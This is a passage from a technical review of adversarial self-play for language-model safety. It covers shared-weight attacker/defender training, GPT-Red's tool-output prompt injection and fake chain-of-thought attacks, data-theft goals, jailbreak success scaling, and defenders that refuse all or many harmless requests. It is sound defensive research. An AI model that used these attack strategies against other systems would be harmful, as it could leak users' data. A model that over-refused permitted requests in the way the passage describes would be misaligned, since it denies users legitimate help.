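The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that always sent that prompt would hold the defender's score to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must hold it at least that low. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore raise its score by refusing everything, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

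The argument requires that the judge recognises every unsafe reply, that the attacker can send any prompt, and that each player can change its strategy while the other's stays the same. The last condition is hard to meet if both players use the same weights. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

Wen and colleagues add that when replies are random, the theorem guarantees safety only on average. Suppose a defender answered a prompt with a useful, safe reply (scoring 1) half the time and an unsafe one (scoring −1) the other half. Its average score would be 0, and the theorem would allow this behaviour if the attacker never sent that prompt at equilibrium. Wen and colleagues' own stricter equilibrium excludes it.

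A defender can also be safe without being useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some equilibria the defender refuses everything. If the attacker sends only requests for which no reply scores better than a refusal, the defender can't gain by answering. The attacker can't gain by changing its requests either, because a defender that refuses everything always scores 0.

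The other extreme is a defender called an oracle, which handles harmful requests safely and gives the best possible answer to all others. An attacker facing the oracle would also send only harmful requests, so this defender scores 0 too. The two defenders differ only on requests that the attacker never sends, so they get the same reward at equilibrium.

This problem comes from the simplified game, so giving the two roles separate weights would not remove it. The stricter equilibrium does help, because it also covers prompts the attacker never sends. Self-RedTeam's actual training also discourages constant refusal. A quarter of the prompts are harmless requests that reach the defender unaltered, and the defender loses reward for refusing them.

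But the penalty does not always work. Llama-3.1-8B trained without private reasoning answered only 52.8 per cent of a set of harmless requests that looked like attacks, down from 98.4 per cent before training. It answered 85.2 per cent when trained with private reasoning, and 93.6 per cent with additional practice on ordinary requests.

### How training one role changes the other

The second criticism by La Malfa and colleagues is about sharing itself. Let *r* be the defender's reward for one exchange. The combined update moves the shared weights in the average direction of

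*r* × (the direction that makes the reply more likely − the direction that makes the attack more likely).

If the defender resists, *r* is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more likely and the failed attack less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model then learns to avoid prompts it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones. If the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. They argue that these two changes conflict because both roles share the same weights, and that the result is a poor compromise for both roles.

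But two separate models would receive the same instructions. A separate attacker also learns to drop attacks that fail, and a separate defender also learns to avoid replies that were harmful. What sharing adds is a side effect of each role's update on the other. Let *g*_A be the direction in which a change to the attacker's behaviour alone would raise the attacker's reward, and *g*_D the equivalent direction for the defender. After a small defender update of size *η*, the attacker's expected reward changes by approximately

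*η*(*g*_A · *g*_D − *g*_D · *g*_D).

The second product is how much worse the attacker does because the defender has improved, which would also affect a separate attacker. The first product arises only because the attacker and defender share weights. It is positive if the two directions agree, so that training the defender also improves the attacker, negative if they conflict, and zero if the two roles depend on different weights.

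In the *xy* game, if *x* and *y* are the same number, one player's step subtracts *ηx* and the other's adds *ηx*, so the number never changes and neither player learns. If the model instead stores two numbers and its role instructions determine which one it uses, the players are as independent as two separate models. A language model could lie anywhere between these extremes. La Malfa and colleagues omit the role instructions from their formulas, so the formulas don't show that the players could be independent. Their analysis therefore proves that sharing can reduce the pressure on the defender, but not that it must. Their experiments compare finished models and do not measure the first product.

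Self-RedTeam's results include some evidence of interference. When Llama-3.1-8B played the attacker, it refused to write the attack 25 per cent of the time, while the three Qwen models refused about 0.1 per cent or less. The researchers describe this as safety leaking into the attacker through the shared weights, and attribute it to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much. Wen and colleagues found that Llama also often refused to write attacks before any co-training, so sharing can't be the only cause.

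A modified Llama provides a better test, because its makers had removed most of its tendency to refuse. Before training, it gave safe replies to only 1.4 per cent of the toxic requests in one benchmark. After self-play, it refused 7.2 per cent of the time as an attacker. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the defender's training carried over to the attacker.

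The Self-RedTeam paper points out that the attacker is only a means of improving the defender, and that the Llama defender improved even though its attacker refused a quarter of its turns. WildJailbreak's success rate against the defender fell from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent. That answers the objection that the pressure disappears, but it leaves open how much better the defender would have become if its attacker had not refused.

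### Separate adapters on one model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a compromise called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They freeze the original model and give each role its own adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights. Updating the attacker then can't change the defender's adapter, and vice versa. In their runs, each adapter had 0.9 to 3.3 per cent as many parameters as the model, so separating the roles doesn't have to double the memory.

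They compared the resulting attackers with Self-RedTeam's on 100 harmful requests at each of two model sizes.

| Attack success, per cent | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-adapter attacker against the original model | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the original model | 18 | 9 |
| Separate-adapter attacker against the Self-RedTeam defender | 17 | 18 |
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the separate-adapter defender | 6 | 6 |

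The first two rows are the better test of the attackers because the target is the same. Both gaps are nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Both the attacker and the defender differ between the last two rows, so we can't tell which made the difference.

Separate weights are only one possible reason for the stronger attacks. At 3B, the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of an attack, so part of the gap reflects a failure to do the task. At 7B, it usually wrote coherent attacks, but they disguised the request less well and were shorter, averaging 90 tokens compared with 251 for the separate-adapter attacker. The learning rates also differed, and Self-RedTeam updated all its weights instead of a small adapter. A run in which both roles shared a single adapter would have isolated the effect of sharing.

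The stronger attackers did not reliably produce better defenders. At 3B, the separate-adapter defender was clearly safer, with DAN attacks succeeding 32.0 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent for Self-RedTeam's defender. At 7B the results were mixed. At 14B, attacks succeeded less often against Self-RedTeam's defender on WildJailbreak (66.1 against 70.6 per cent) and HarmBench (5.6 against 9.3 per cent), but slightly more often on DAN (46.7 against 44.6 per cent).

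Training the adapters also sometimes broke down. In one 7B run, HarmBench attacks succeeded 19.4 per cent of the time after 50 steps and 98.4 per cent after 100, when the defender answered only 3.2 per cent of a set of harmless requests. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models produced nonsense, typically a string of exclamation marks. The 7B defender in the main comparison came from a run with a smaller adapter.

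### Two whole models, or one after all

Wen and colleagues go further with MAGIC, which trains two complete models in turn. They argue that opposing goals inevitably cause conflicting gradients in a shared model. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 19.8 per cent of the time against their 7B defender and 44.2 per cent of the time against Self-RedTeam's. MAGIC's defender was also safer against five automated attack methods not used in its training. In longer conversations the gap was small, with attackers reaching 85.4 per cent of harmful goals against MAGIC's defender and 89.9 per cent against Self-RedTeam's.

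MAGIC differs from Self-RedTeam in more than its weights. Its attacker begins with supervised training on 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. MAGIC also uses a different learning algorithm. The judge used to train its defender also scored the comparison.

We can see how much these other choices matter by comparing defenders that trained without a learning attacker, since no attacker update could have interfered with them. Wen and colleagues' defender, trained against a frozen attacker, gave in to 12.7 per cent of WildJailbreak's attacks, while Self-RedTeam's 7B defender, trained on fixed prompts, gave in to 56.6 per cent. The two papers scored replies differently and used different training prompts, but neither defender shared weights with an attacker, so a gap this large means that MAGIC's lead can't be credited to separate weights.

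The most direct comparison favours sharing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, describe Safety Self-Play (SSP), in which one model plays both roles. A judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (a complete failure), and the rewards are

attacker: (score − 1)/4, defender: (5 − score)/4.

The two always add up to 1. SSP also saves the requests on which the attacker failed and the attacks that the defender failed to resist, and trains on them again. It chooses among the saved cases by

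(1 − latest reward) + *c*√(ln *N*/(*n* + 1)),

where *N* is the number of saved cases, *n* is how often training has already replayed this one, and *c* sets how much to favour neglected cases. Once the model does well enough on a case, SSP removes it. The method therefore has a memory for difficult attacks, much as a league has for old opponents, but it forgets a case after the model has solved it.

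When Wang and colleagues removed the shared model from SSP, the average success rate of six attacks against the Qwen defender rose from 2.0 to 6.2 per cent. Each attack also succeeded more often on all four models they tested. If interference dominated, the gradient argument would predict a fall instead. But this is a single ablation of one method, and the differences are only a few points, so it doesn't show whether sharing a model is better in general.

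SSP's attacker succeeded against GPT-4o on 59.0 per cent of HarmBench requests, about as often as Jailbreak-R1 (57.5 per cent), an attacker trained specifically for the task with a reward for variety. So a shared model can produce a strong attacker, even though Self-RedTeam's smaller models did not.

### The same abilities and the same blind spots

Much of the appeal of using a single model is that the attacker and defender start with the same knowledge and reasoning ability. A developer can keep that advantage without sharing weights throughout training by starting with two copies of one model and letting each specialise. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play works this way, and OpenAI's GPT-Red also starts from a production model. Self-RedTeam's runs lasted only about 200 steps and hardly changed general knowledge, with the 14B model scoring 78.9 per cent on the MMLU test both before and after. Two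 copies would have stayed about equal in general ability over such a short run. Continuous sharing of weights would matter more if the defender learned substantial new abilities during training, though a developer could also restart the attacker from the improved defender.

Even when the adversary and the model it tests have equal general ability, the adversary's role can be harder. Tseng and colleagues showed in Go experiments that finding attacks can take far more effort than learning to resist them.

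A shared starting point can also give both roles the same blind spots. This may be why KataGo's self-play missed its weakness with rings of stones. If both sides evaluate such a ring as safe, neither is likely to try to capture one. Similarly, a language model that fails to recognise a disguised request as dangerous might never try that disguise as an attacker. Reinforcement learning can overcome this if the attacker tries such an attack, because the judge rewards any attack that works, even one the model rated unlikely to succeed.

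If the adversary and the model it tests start from the same weights but are then trained separately, their updates no longer interfere with each other, but these inherited gaps remain. La Malfa and colleagues found that their own attacks and Self-RedTeam's covered similar regions of embedding space, even though the wording differed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's limited creativity restricts the variety of SSP's attacks, and they suggest bringing in outside knowledge. MAGIC does some of this by using supervised training to teach the attacker strategies from an existing collection.

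The judge can have the same gaps as the defender. TriPlay-RL, another method from 2026, adds an evaluator as a third role, which La Malfa and colleagues describe as a way to stabilise training. If an evaluator came from the same original model as the defender, it could miss replies that the defender also fails to recognise as dangerous, and the attacker would get no reward for eliciting them.

A developer can check for shared blind spots by training two attackers against the same frozen defender with equal budgets, one a copy of the defender and the other a model from a different family. Counting the failures that each attacker finds and the other misses is more useful than comparing their success rates, because two attackers with the same rate may be breaking the defender on different requests.

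## Do varied opponents keep language-model attackers competitive?

A separate attacker can train against several different defenders, or saved versions of the same one, as AlphaStar's agents did in their league. In experiments that tried this with language models, the attackers kept up with their defenders and sometimes pulled ahead. Only a few of these experiments repeated the training without the extra opponents, so it is less clear how much the variety contributed.

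### How GPT-Red trains

The largest run of this kind produced GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it against a range of its models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. It also included ordinary training tasks so the attacker would keep general skills such as following instructions.

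Each round begins with a defender, an ordinary task such as researching a question on the web, and a harmful goal such as sending private data to an outside address. The training system pauses the defender at a chosen point, usually just after it has called a tool, and lets the attacker rewrite part of the tool's output. The attacker can first try drafts on the defender and see how it responds, but these trials earn no reward. The attacker then submits a final version, the defender resumes its task with the rewritten output, and reinforcement learning updates both models based on the result.

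The trials let the attacker adapt to a particular defender within a single round. In a test, a frozen attacker broke more cases by revising one draft after another than by making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

An attacker with this much access could cheat by changing something no outsider controls, such as a privileged settings file. Programs and language models check every attack, and invalid ones get no reward. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and merely ask the defender to translate or reformat it. This blocks a shortcut similar to the one AdvGRPO's attackers learned.

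The attacker is usually rewarded if a valid attack achieves the harmful goal, while the defender is rewarded only if it resists the attack and also finishes the user's task. If an injection confuses the defender so that it neither leaks the data nor finishes the task, neither side is rewarded, so the attacker can't succeed by merely disrupting the task, nor the defender by abandoning it.

### Did the attacker keep improving?

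Wallace and colleagues studied how training progressed in smaller, controlled runs. The attacker was an internal model without the usual refusals, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The defender had to obey a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN. The attacker wrote a lower-priority message meant to make the defender disobey.

The attack success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered. Wallace and colleagues attribute the dips to the defender learning to resist a strategy, and the recoveries to the attacker finding another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks only later. The curve alone can't confirm this explanation, because an attacker that kept returning to earlier strategies after the defender had forgotten them would produce the same curve.

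The cross-play results are stronger evidence. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender. An attacker that was only cycling through the same tricks would have done worse against defenders that had just learned to resist its current one. However, the comparison covers one kind of task, and all the attackers and defenders came from the same run. The attacker was also larger than the defender in these experiments, an advantage that GPT-Red did not have over GPT-5.5.

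GPT-Red also performed well in tests outside its training. On scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, its attacks succeeded in more cases than those of the human competitors or of GPT-5.5, which could also try out drafts. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, so the gaps between the two measure what the extra training added.

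In the controlled runs, defenders that trained against a learning attacker became robust faster, and ended up more robust on held-out tests, than defenders that faced a frozen attacker, even one that could revise its drafts. When only the attacker learned, it did well against its own target but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat one kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for this last result, but it fits Tava's tentative finding that a learning defender delays narrowing.

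### One defender or nine

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often narrowed to one class of attack. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's weaknesses.

An invented example shows why the attacker also needs a way to tell its opponents apart.

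| Attack success, per cent (invented figures) | Defender A | Defender B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of attack | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Second kind of attack | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| Third kind of attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An attacker that doesn't know which defender it faces does best by always using the third kind of attack, so adding a second defender does not make its attacks more varied. If it can test a draft on the defender first, it can use the first kind against A and the second against B, and succeed 80 per cent of the time. The trial runs in GPT-Red's training make this possible.

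Wallace and colleagues tested the idea by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then replayed the attacks found against each defender on the other eight, and the successful ones did not always transfer. This is good evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks, but weaker evidence that its strategies varied, because one strategy reworded for each target might also fail to transfer. Because the defenders were frozen, the test also doesn't show whether the attacker would keep up such variety against nine defenders that were all learning.

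OpenAI's other attackers were less varied. One run specialised in imitating the defender's reasoning, another in forging system instructions, and a third in short, oddly formatted messages. The collections OpenAI used to test GPT-5.6 include attacks from all three, so some of the variety in its attacks came from combining separate runs.

### Testing GPT-5.6 with its own attackers

GPT-5.6 trained on attacks that GPT-Red wrote, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. This final stage is therefore closer to training on a large, well-made collection of attacks, as He and colleagues do in PIPETTE, than to co-training.

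In the main held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in the competition scenarios and could test draft attacks on each one. Its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4 per cent. The exercise left out the protections around a deployed model, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to succeed less often.

But the figure is an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. GPT-Red never trained against GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't measure the best-response gap. KataGo's patched network also looked safe until its attacker trained further.

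The largest improvement was against fake chain-of-thought attacks. These imitate the private reasoning a model writes before it acts, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's text for its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. GPT-5.1 had received other robustness training, but every production model since GPT-5.2 has been trained on attacks by GPT-Red or its predecessors. The gain therefore reflects several generations of this training, along with everything else that changed between the two models.

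Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests, which left more room for failure. In one, they ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on task collections left out of training, and on coding agents, an area left out entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89 per cent in the best case. Scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100 per cent.

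The same family of attackers thus supplied the training attacks and most of the tests. If every attacker in the family misses some kind of attack, GPT-5.6 may never have learned to resist it, and these tests wouldn't reveal that.

Attacks written by people provide a partial check, since those people did not share GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the competition's collection; the one recorded success was found to be a grading error. This makes it less likely that the model learned to resist only GPT-Red's style. But people wrote those attacks against earlier models and did not adapt them to GPT-5.6's responses. As MetaSecAlign showed, a defender can resist a fixed collection of attacks and still fail against a search. GPT-Red had also found more working attacks than people in these scenarios, so a model that mostly resists GPT-Red should also resist the human attacks. A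 competition in which people could adapt to GPT-5.6 would be more informative, especially since human competitors in the tests by Nasr and colleagues succeeded where automated search had failed.

### Saved opponents for both sides

CoER, published in September 2026, shows more clearly what past opponents add, because OpenAI did not publish a full-scale run with fewer opponents. Its attacker and defender both start from Qwen3.5-9B, and Zhang and colleagues also use up to four saved versions of each, which do not learn. In 40 per cent of the attacked training tasks, the current attacker faces the current defender. Another 25 per cent pair a saved attacker with the current defender, 25 per cent pair the current attacker with a saved defender, and 10 per cent use fixed templates.

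CoER chooses saved models mainly by their average reward. A new model must first complete 32 scored tasks in each of seven groups, after which better-performing models are more likely to stay in use. AlphaStar's league instead favoured opponents that the current agent was losing to. CoER could drop an old attacker that is the only one able to exploit a new weakness in the defender, because the attacker's average includes tasks against defenders that did not have that weakness.

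To measure the effect of history, Zhang and colleagues trained four versions once each. They ran the attackers against two frozen targets: the untrained base model and the defender from the run with history on both sides. They also tested each version's defender against the same attacker. The second column below follows from the mix of opponents, because a task that uses a saved model trains only the other side.

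| Saved opponents | Attacked tasks that train the attacker, per cent | Attacker's success against the base model, per cent | Attacker's success against the co-trained defender, per cent | Common attacker's success against this version's defender, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 57.40 | 27.40 | 28.48 |
| Saved attackers for the defender | 40 | 58.20 | 27.70 | 27.97 |
| Saved defenders for the attacker | 90 | 63.10 | 29.15 | 27.55 |
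| Both | 65 | 65.65 | 29.78 | 26.37 |

The two attacker-success columns count only runs in which the agent reached a planted injection. Training against saved defenders raised the attacker's success rate against the base model by nearly 6 points, and history on both sides raised it by about 8 points. Extra practice is an unlikely explanation, because the attacker trained with history on both sides learned from a smaller share of the tasks than the one trained without history.

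However, testing against the base model favours attackers that kept practising on early saved defenders. Every defender started as the base model, so the early ones resembled it, and these attackers were partly practising for the test. Against the co-trained defender, the best and worst attackers were only 2.4 points apart, a little over one standard error, and the best one had trained alongside that defender. The differences between the defenders' results are about as small. Training against past opponents therefore seems to help an attacker keep its ability to beat weaker models, but these runs are poor evidence that it makes the attacker better at breaking a hardened one.

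The training records show that the attacker did not fall behind. The attacking side's success rate rose from 29 per cent in the first quarter of the run to 40 per cent in the last, even though the defender was also learning. Against the current defender, the current attacker did slightly worse than saved attackers in the first third of the run, but 7.6 points better in the last third. The current defender was harder to break than saved defenders throughout. These comparisons are only a rough substitute for a cross-play table because the tasks and saved models changed during the run, but both sides appear to have improved, with the attacker improving faster.

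### What made CoER's defender safe

Most of the defender's gain came after co-training. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carry out the training tasks while saved attackers tried to mislead them. They kept the runs in which the stronger model resisted the attack and finished the task, added some successful runs without an attack, and trained the defender to imitate the resulting 5,760 runs. The attack success rate fell from 25.78 to 0.22 per cent, and the share of tasks that the defender completed safely rose from 54.84 to 76.24 per cent.

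They then measured separately how much the co-trained defender and the co-trained attackers contributed. All four versions in the next table learned from the same teachers, with the same number of demonstrations and training steps.

| Attack success, per cent | Demonstrations made under fixed attacks | Demonstrations made under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the base model | 15.00 | 5.98 |
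| Starting from the co-trained defender | 9.01 | 0.25 |

A defender that had never taken part in co-training reached 5.98 per cent by imitating teachers under attack, far better than co-training alone achieved. In this experiment, the attackers were more useful for producing difficult examples that a stronger model could solve than as direct opponents. But the attacker in the test came from the same co-training run as the attackers that shaped the better demonstrations, which probably widens the gap between the two columns.

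The defender did much less well against an outside attacker, GPT-5.4, which wrote the injections for a separate benchmark and was allowed one rewrite if the first attempt failed. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 37.4 per cent of cases against the base model, 15.8 per cent against the co-trained defender and 14.1 per cent against the final one. The last stage had cut the success rate of CoER's own attacker more than a hundredfold, but it lowered GPT-5.4's by less than two percentage points, which could be chance. That stage did raise the share of tasks completed safely from 70.4 to 77.1 per cent. The near-zero rate on the main test is therefore better evidence about CoER's own attackers than about attackers in general.

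Zhang and colleagues also froze the final defender and continued training one of the saved attackers against it. The attacker's success rate began at 0.36 per cent, peaked at 0.59 per cent and then fell back. They take this as further evidence of robustness. At the starting rate, though, 128 attempts would contain no successes about 63 per cent of the time, so the attacker had very little to learn from, like the chess program of Timbers and colleagues. More attempts made a larger difference than more training. Four saved attackers with two attempts each together broke 4.97 per cent of the cases, compared with 0.25 per cent for a single attempt.

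### Saved attackers for the defender alone

An earlier paper by Google researchers, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), introduced ARLAS, a method that trains only the defender against past versions of its opponent. The defender is an agent that does tasks on web pages while holding made-up private data about its user. The attacker adds text to the pages and wins if the agent leaks any of the data. Both models first learn from examples that larger models produced, because otherwise they would rarely succeed.

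The agent then trains against all the saved attackers, each chosen with equal probability, so that it doesn't forget how to resist old attacks. The attacker trains only against the latest agent. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker look for new weaknesses instead of repeating attacks that work only on outdated versions of the agent. CoER's ablation suggests otherwise, since its attacker gained more from its own history than from the defender's. The two are compatible if training against old defenders mainly preserves an attacker's success against those defenders.

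The cross-play results cover five stages of training, averaged over three runs. Later attackers did better against each saved agent, and later agents resisted each saved attacker better. The attack success rate rose over training when attacker and agent came from the same stage. As in CoER, both sides improved and the attacker improved faster, even though it met only one defender at a time. The reinforcement learning lasted 15 rounds, so in a longer run the attacker might have stopped improving or narrowed its range of attacks.

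Removing the saved attackers made the agent easier to break on unseen web tasks. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, attacks succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time against the original Gemma model, 5.4 per cent against the ARLAS agent and 6.6 per cent against the version without saved attackers. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population is critical, but SPAG, an older method they adapted for comparison, also reached 5.4 per cent while pairing only the latest attacker with the latest agent. SPAG also uses a different learning algorithm, but its result shows that a defender can make this small gain without saved attackers.

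Splitting the agent's training episodes equally among the attackers would also become a problem in a longer run. By the fifteenth round, the newest attacker would be in only one in 15 episodes. A similar rule slowed learning in AlphaStar's ablation.

Wang and colleagues report that the attacks grew more diverse during training, measured by the average distance between the embeddings of attacks from all the attackers saved so far. This average can rise even when each attacker is narrow. If the first attacker always wrote the same attack and the second always wrote a different one, the average would go from zero to half the distance between the two attacks. The result shows that successive attackers differed, which is useful for the agent, but not that any single attacker wrote varied attacks.

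### An early population and two recent pairs

Using populations of both attackers and defenders is an older idea than any of these systems. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied PSRO to conversations between models with 3 billion parameters. In each iteration of their method, GRTS, a new attacker trains against an equilibrium mixture of the saved defenders, with a bonus for differing from the saved attackers. A new defender then trains against the saved attackers in the same way.

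The last attacker succeeded against the untrained defender 70 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the untrained attacker. Estimated exploitability, measured in units of a model's toxicity score, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. Ma and colleagues interpret this as approaching an equilibrium, but such an estimate is only a lower bound on exploitability.

Models trained against one fixed opponent did well against it but badly against GRTS opponents. A defender trained against one fixed attacker averaged a toxicity score of −9.65 against that attacker, where a negative score means safe replies, but +7.43 against a GRTS attacker. An attacker trained against one fixed defender scored +10.02 against that defender but −6.90 against a GRTS defender. These results support training against more than one fixed opponent, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from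 keeping a population and how much from letting both sides learn.

Ma and colleagues also argue that red teaming has the spinning-top shape Czarnecki and colleagues described, because the spread of scores rose and then fell during training. A wide spread can come from differences in strength as well as from cycles, so this is weak evidence that red teaming needs a large population.

An attacker can become strong without varied opponents. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduces AdvGame, which trains a single attacker and a single defender together. The attacker writes each prompt in one pass, without search or revision, but with ten prompts per request it performed about as well as strong attacks that adapt to their target. AdvGame relies instead on a more dependable training signal. A judge compares pairs of replies rather than scoring each one separately, which should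 make it harder for either model to exploit the judge's errors. In one version, the training examples also come from a running average of the model's weights rather than the latest weights. Nowinowski and Krawiec used similar averaging to reduce cycling in image generators, but neither method brings back forgotten opponents.

*AgentSafeEvo* (October 2026) also trains only the current attacker and defender. The attacker first learns from examples, then writes several tasks from each starting point, and the defender attempts each task several times. The attacker's reward for a task is the negative of the defender's average reward on it. The method also weights tasks according to how much the defender's results vary.

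### Replacing the weakest attacker

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the same month, is closer to the league. It trained four attackers to hide security flaws in software and four defenders to find them, each a small adapter on the same frozen model. An attacker must complete a programming task while introducing a known type of flaw, and it gets no reward unless the changed program runs and passes its tests, and a real exploit works on it. A harmless change therefore can't succeed just because a model judges it harmful, which removes one of the main differences between red teaming and StarCraft.

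Pahwa and colleagues report that a single attacker and defender settle on one strategy, after which both stop learning. They also note that the defender's reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, as in run B of the invented example. To avoid mistaking the higher reward for progress, they test the defender against an outside attacker and saved opponents.

PRPO removes the weakest model from a population every 50 rounds. A model's fitness combines its results with how much it differs from its nearest neighbour. The replacement is either a randomly altered copy or a blend of two survivors. On jailbreaks, PRPO lowered attack success from 36.0 to 4.6 per cent, according to a judge not used in training. WildGuard, an established safety filter, allowed 8.9 per cent.

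These figures show that a population can produce a good defender, but not how much the population itself contributed. The closest ablation tests a different use of the population, as a source of peers for scoring attackers. PRPO scores each attacker relative to another that faced the same task and opponents, so the difference reflects skill and luck instead of the difficulty of the task. This improved the defenders' accuracy at finding flaws by 2.3 percentage points compared with using results on other tasks as the baseline. Comparing several attempts by one model worked equally well but required twice as much checking, so the benefit of using peers instead was saved computation.

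PRPO also gives attackers less reason to specialise than GPT-Red does. An attacker's reward depends on the average performance of all four defenders. A change that completely fools one defender and no others earns about a quarter of the maximum, while one that half-fools all four earns about half. This favours attacks that work on every defender, as in the invented example where the attacker could not tell its opponents apart. The diversity term in the fitness score favours specialisation, but it applies only when the method decides which model to remove.

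### How close are these systems to a league?

Each system borrows a different part of the league.

| System | The attacker trains against | The defender trains against | Restarts or replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Many defenders | The current attacker | None |
| CoER | Current and saved defenders | Current and saved attackers, and fixed templates | None |
| ARLAS | The latest defender | All saved attackers equally | None |
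| GRTS | An equilibrium mixture of saved defenders | An equilibrium mixture of saved attackers | Each new attacker starts from the same initial model |
| PRPO | Four current defenders | Four current attackers | The weakest is replaced every 50 rounds |
| AdvGame and *AgentSafeEvo* | The latest defender | The latest attacker | None |

CoER comes closest to AlphaStar's league in its use of memory, since its attacker and defender both face a mixture of current and past opponents. GPT-Red has the widest range of opponents, because its defenders include different production models, not just saved versions from one run. Unlike AlphaStar's league, which had main exploiters and league exploiters, none of these systems gives different attackers different jobs.

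That gap may be smaller than it looks, because a red-team attacker, unlike AlphaStar's main agents, never has to defend itself and so is already free to take risks. In ARLAS, the attacker trains only against the latest defender, which is roughly what a main exploiter does. The missing piece is a group of such attackers working at the same time, some trying to beat the newest defender and others looking for weaknesses that all the saved defenders share. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues trained against their finished defender acted as an exploiter, but the defender had already stopped learning and could not benefit from what the attacker found.

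No one has tested resets separately either. GRTS effectively resets the attacker by starting each new one from the same initial model, but Ma and colleagues did not compare this with letting the previous attacker continue. PRPO's replacements inherit their skills from surviving models, so they are more like the exploiters that Han and colleagues trained than like AlphaStar's. A reset might help a language-model attacker more than a StarCraft agent, because reinforcement learning can narrow the attacker to a single template while its original model can still produce many others. But a reset might also leave the attacker too weak to win at all against a defender that has kept learning, as Han and colleagues found.

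A fair test would compare three setups with the same total compute: one attacker trained continuously, several trained continuously, and several restarted at intervals. An outside attacker would then test the resulting defenders, since CoER's results show how much its results can differ from those of the attackers used in training. Even a small test would need considerable compute. CoER's co-training used 56 GPUs for one learning attacker, one learning defender and at most four saved versions of each, and 40 of those GPUs only ran the models against each other.

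## Can the adversary keep up as the tested model grows more capable?

The experiments so far set an attacker against models from one training run or against finished models. Developers also have to test a series of increasingly capable models. Wallace and colleagues expect what they call a flywheel, in which each more robust GPT model gives the next attacker more to learn from, and that attacker helps make the following model more robust.

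Training an adversary alongside a model works only if each new attacker sometimes beats the new model, since an attacker that always fails learns nothing. A developer can help the attacker keep up by starting it from the newest model's weights and letting it query the defender many times before submitting an attack, as was done with GPT-Red. In one task, GPT-Red used its queries to find a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups. The developer can also run the attacker for longer than most outsiders could afford and give it information they lack. GPT-Red often received the probabilities that the defender had assigned to each token, and a developer could supply the defender's internal states too.

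### When the defender is more capable

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how often attackers without these advantages succeeded in jailbreaking their targets, across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models, each fine-tuned on about 1,500 harmful examples so that it would not refuse to write attacks. None had learned from attacking its target. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four published attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request, and a separate judge scored the replies afterwards.

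Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its own score. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve. If the attacker's score is *u* and the target's is *v*, both as fractions, the capability gap is

*δ* = ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) − ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)),

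and the fitted success rate *S* satisfies

ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)) = *kδ* + *b*.

The median curve has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, so an attacker with the same score as its target succeeds on about 31 per cent of requests. To forecast how well human red-teamers will do, Panfilov and colleagues treated them as attackers with a score of 89.8 per cent. The formula then gives these predictions.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score, per cent | Capability gap | Predicted success of the human red-teamer, per cent |
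|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.79 | 64 |
| 89.8 | 0 | 31 |
| 95 | −0.77 | 11 |
| 99 | −2.42 | 0.7 |

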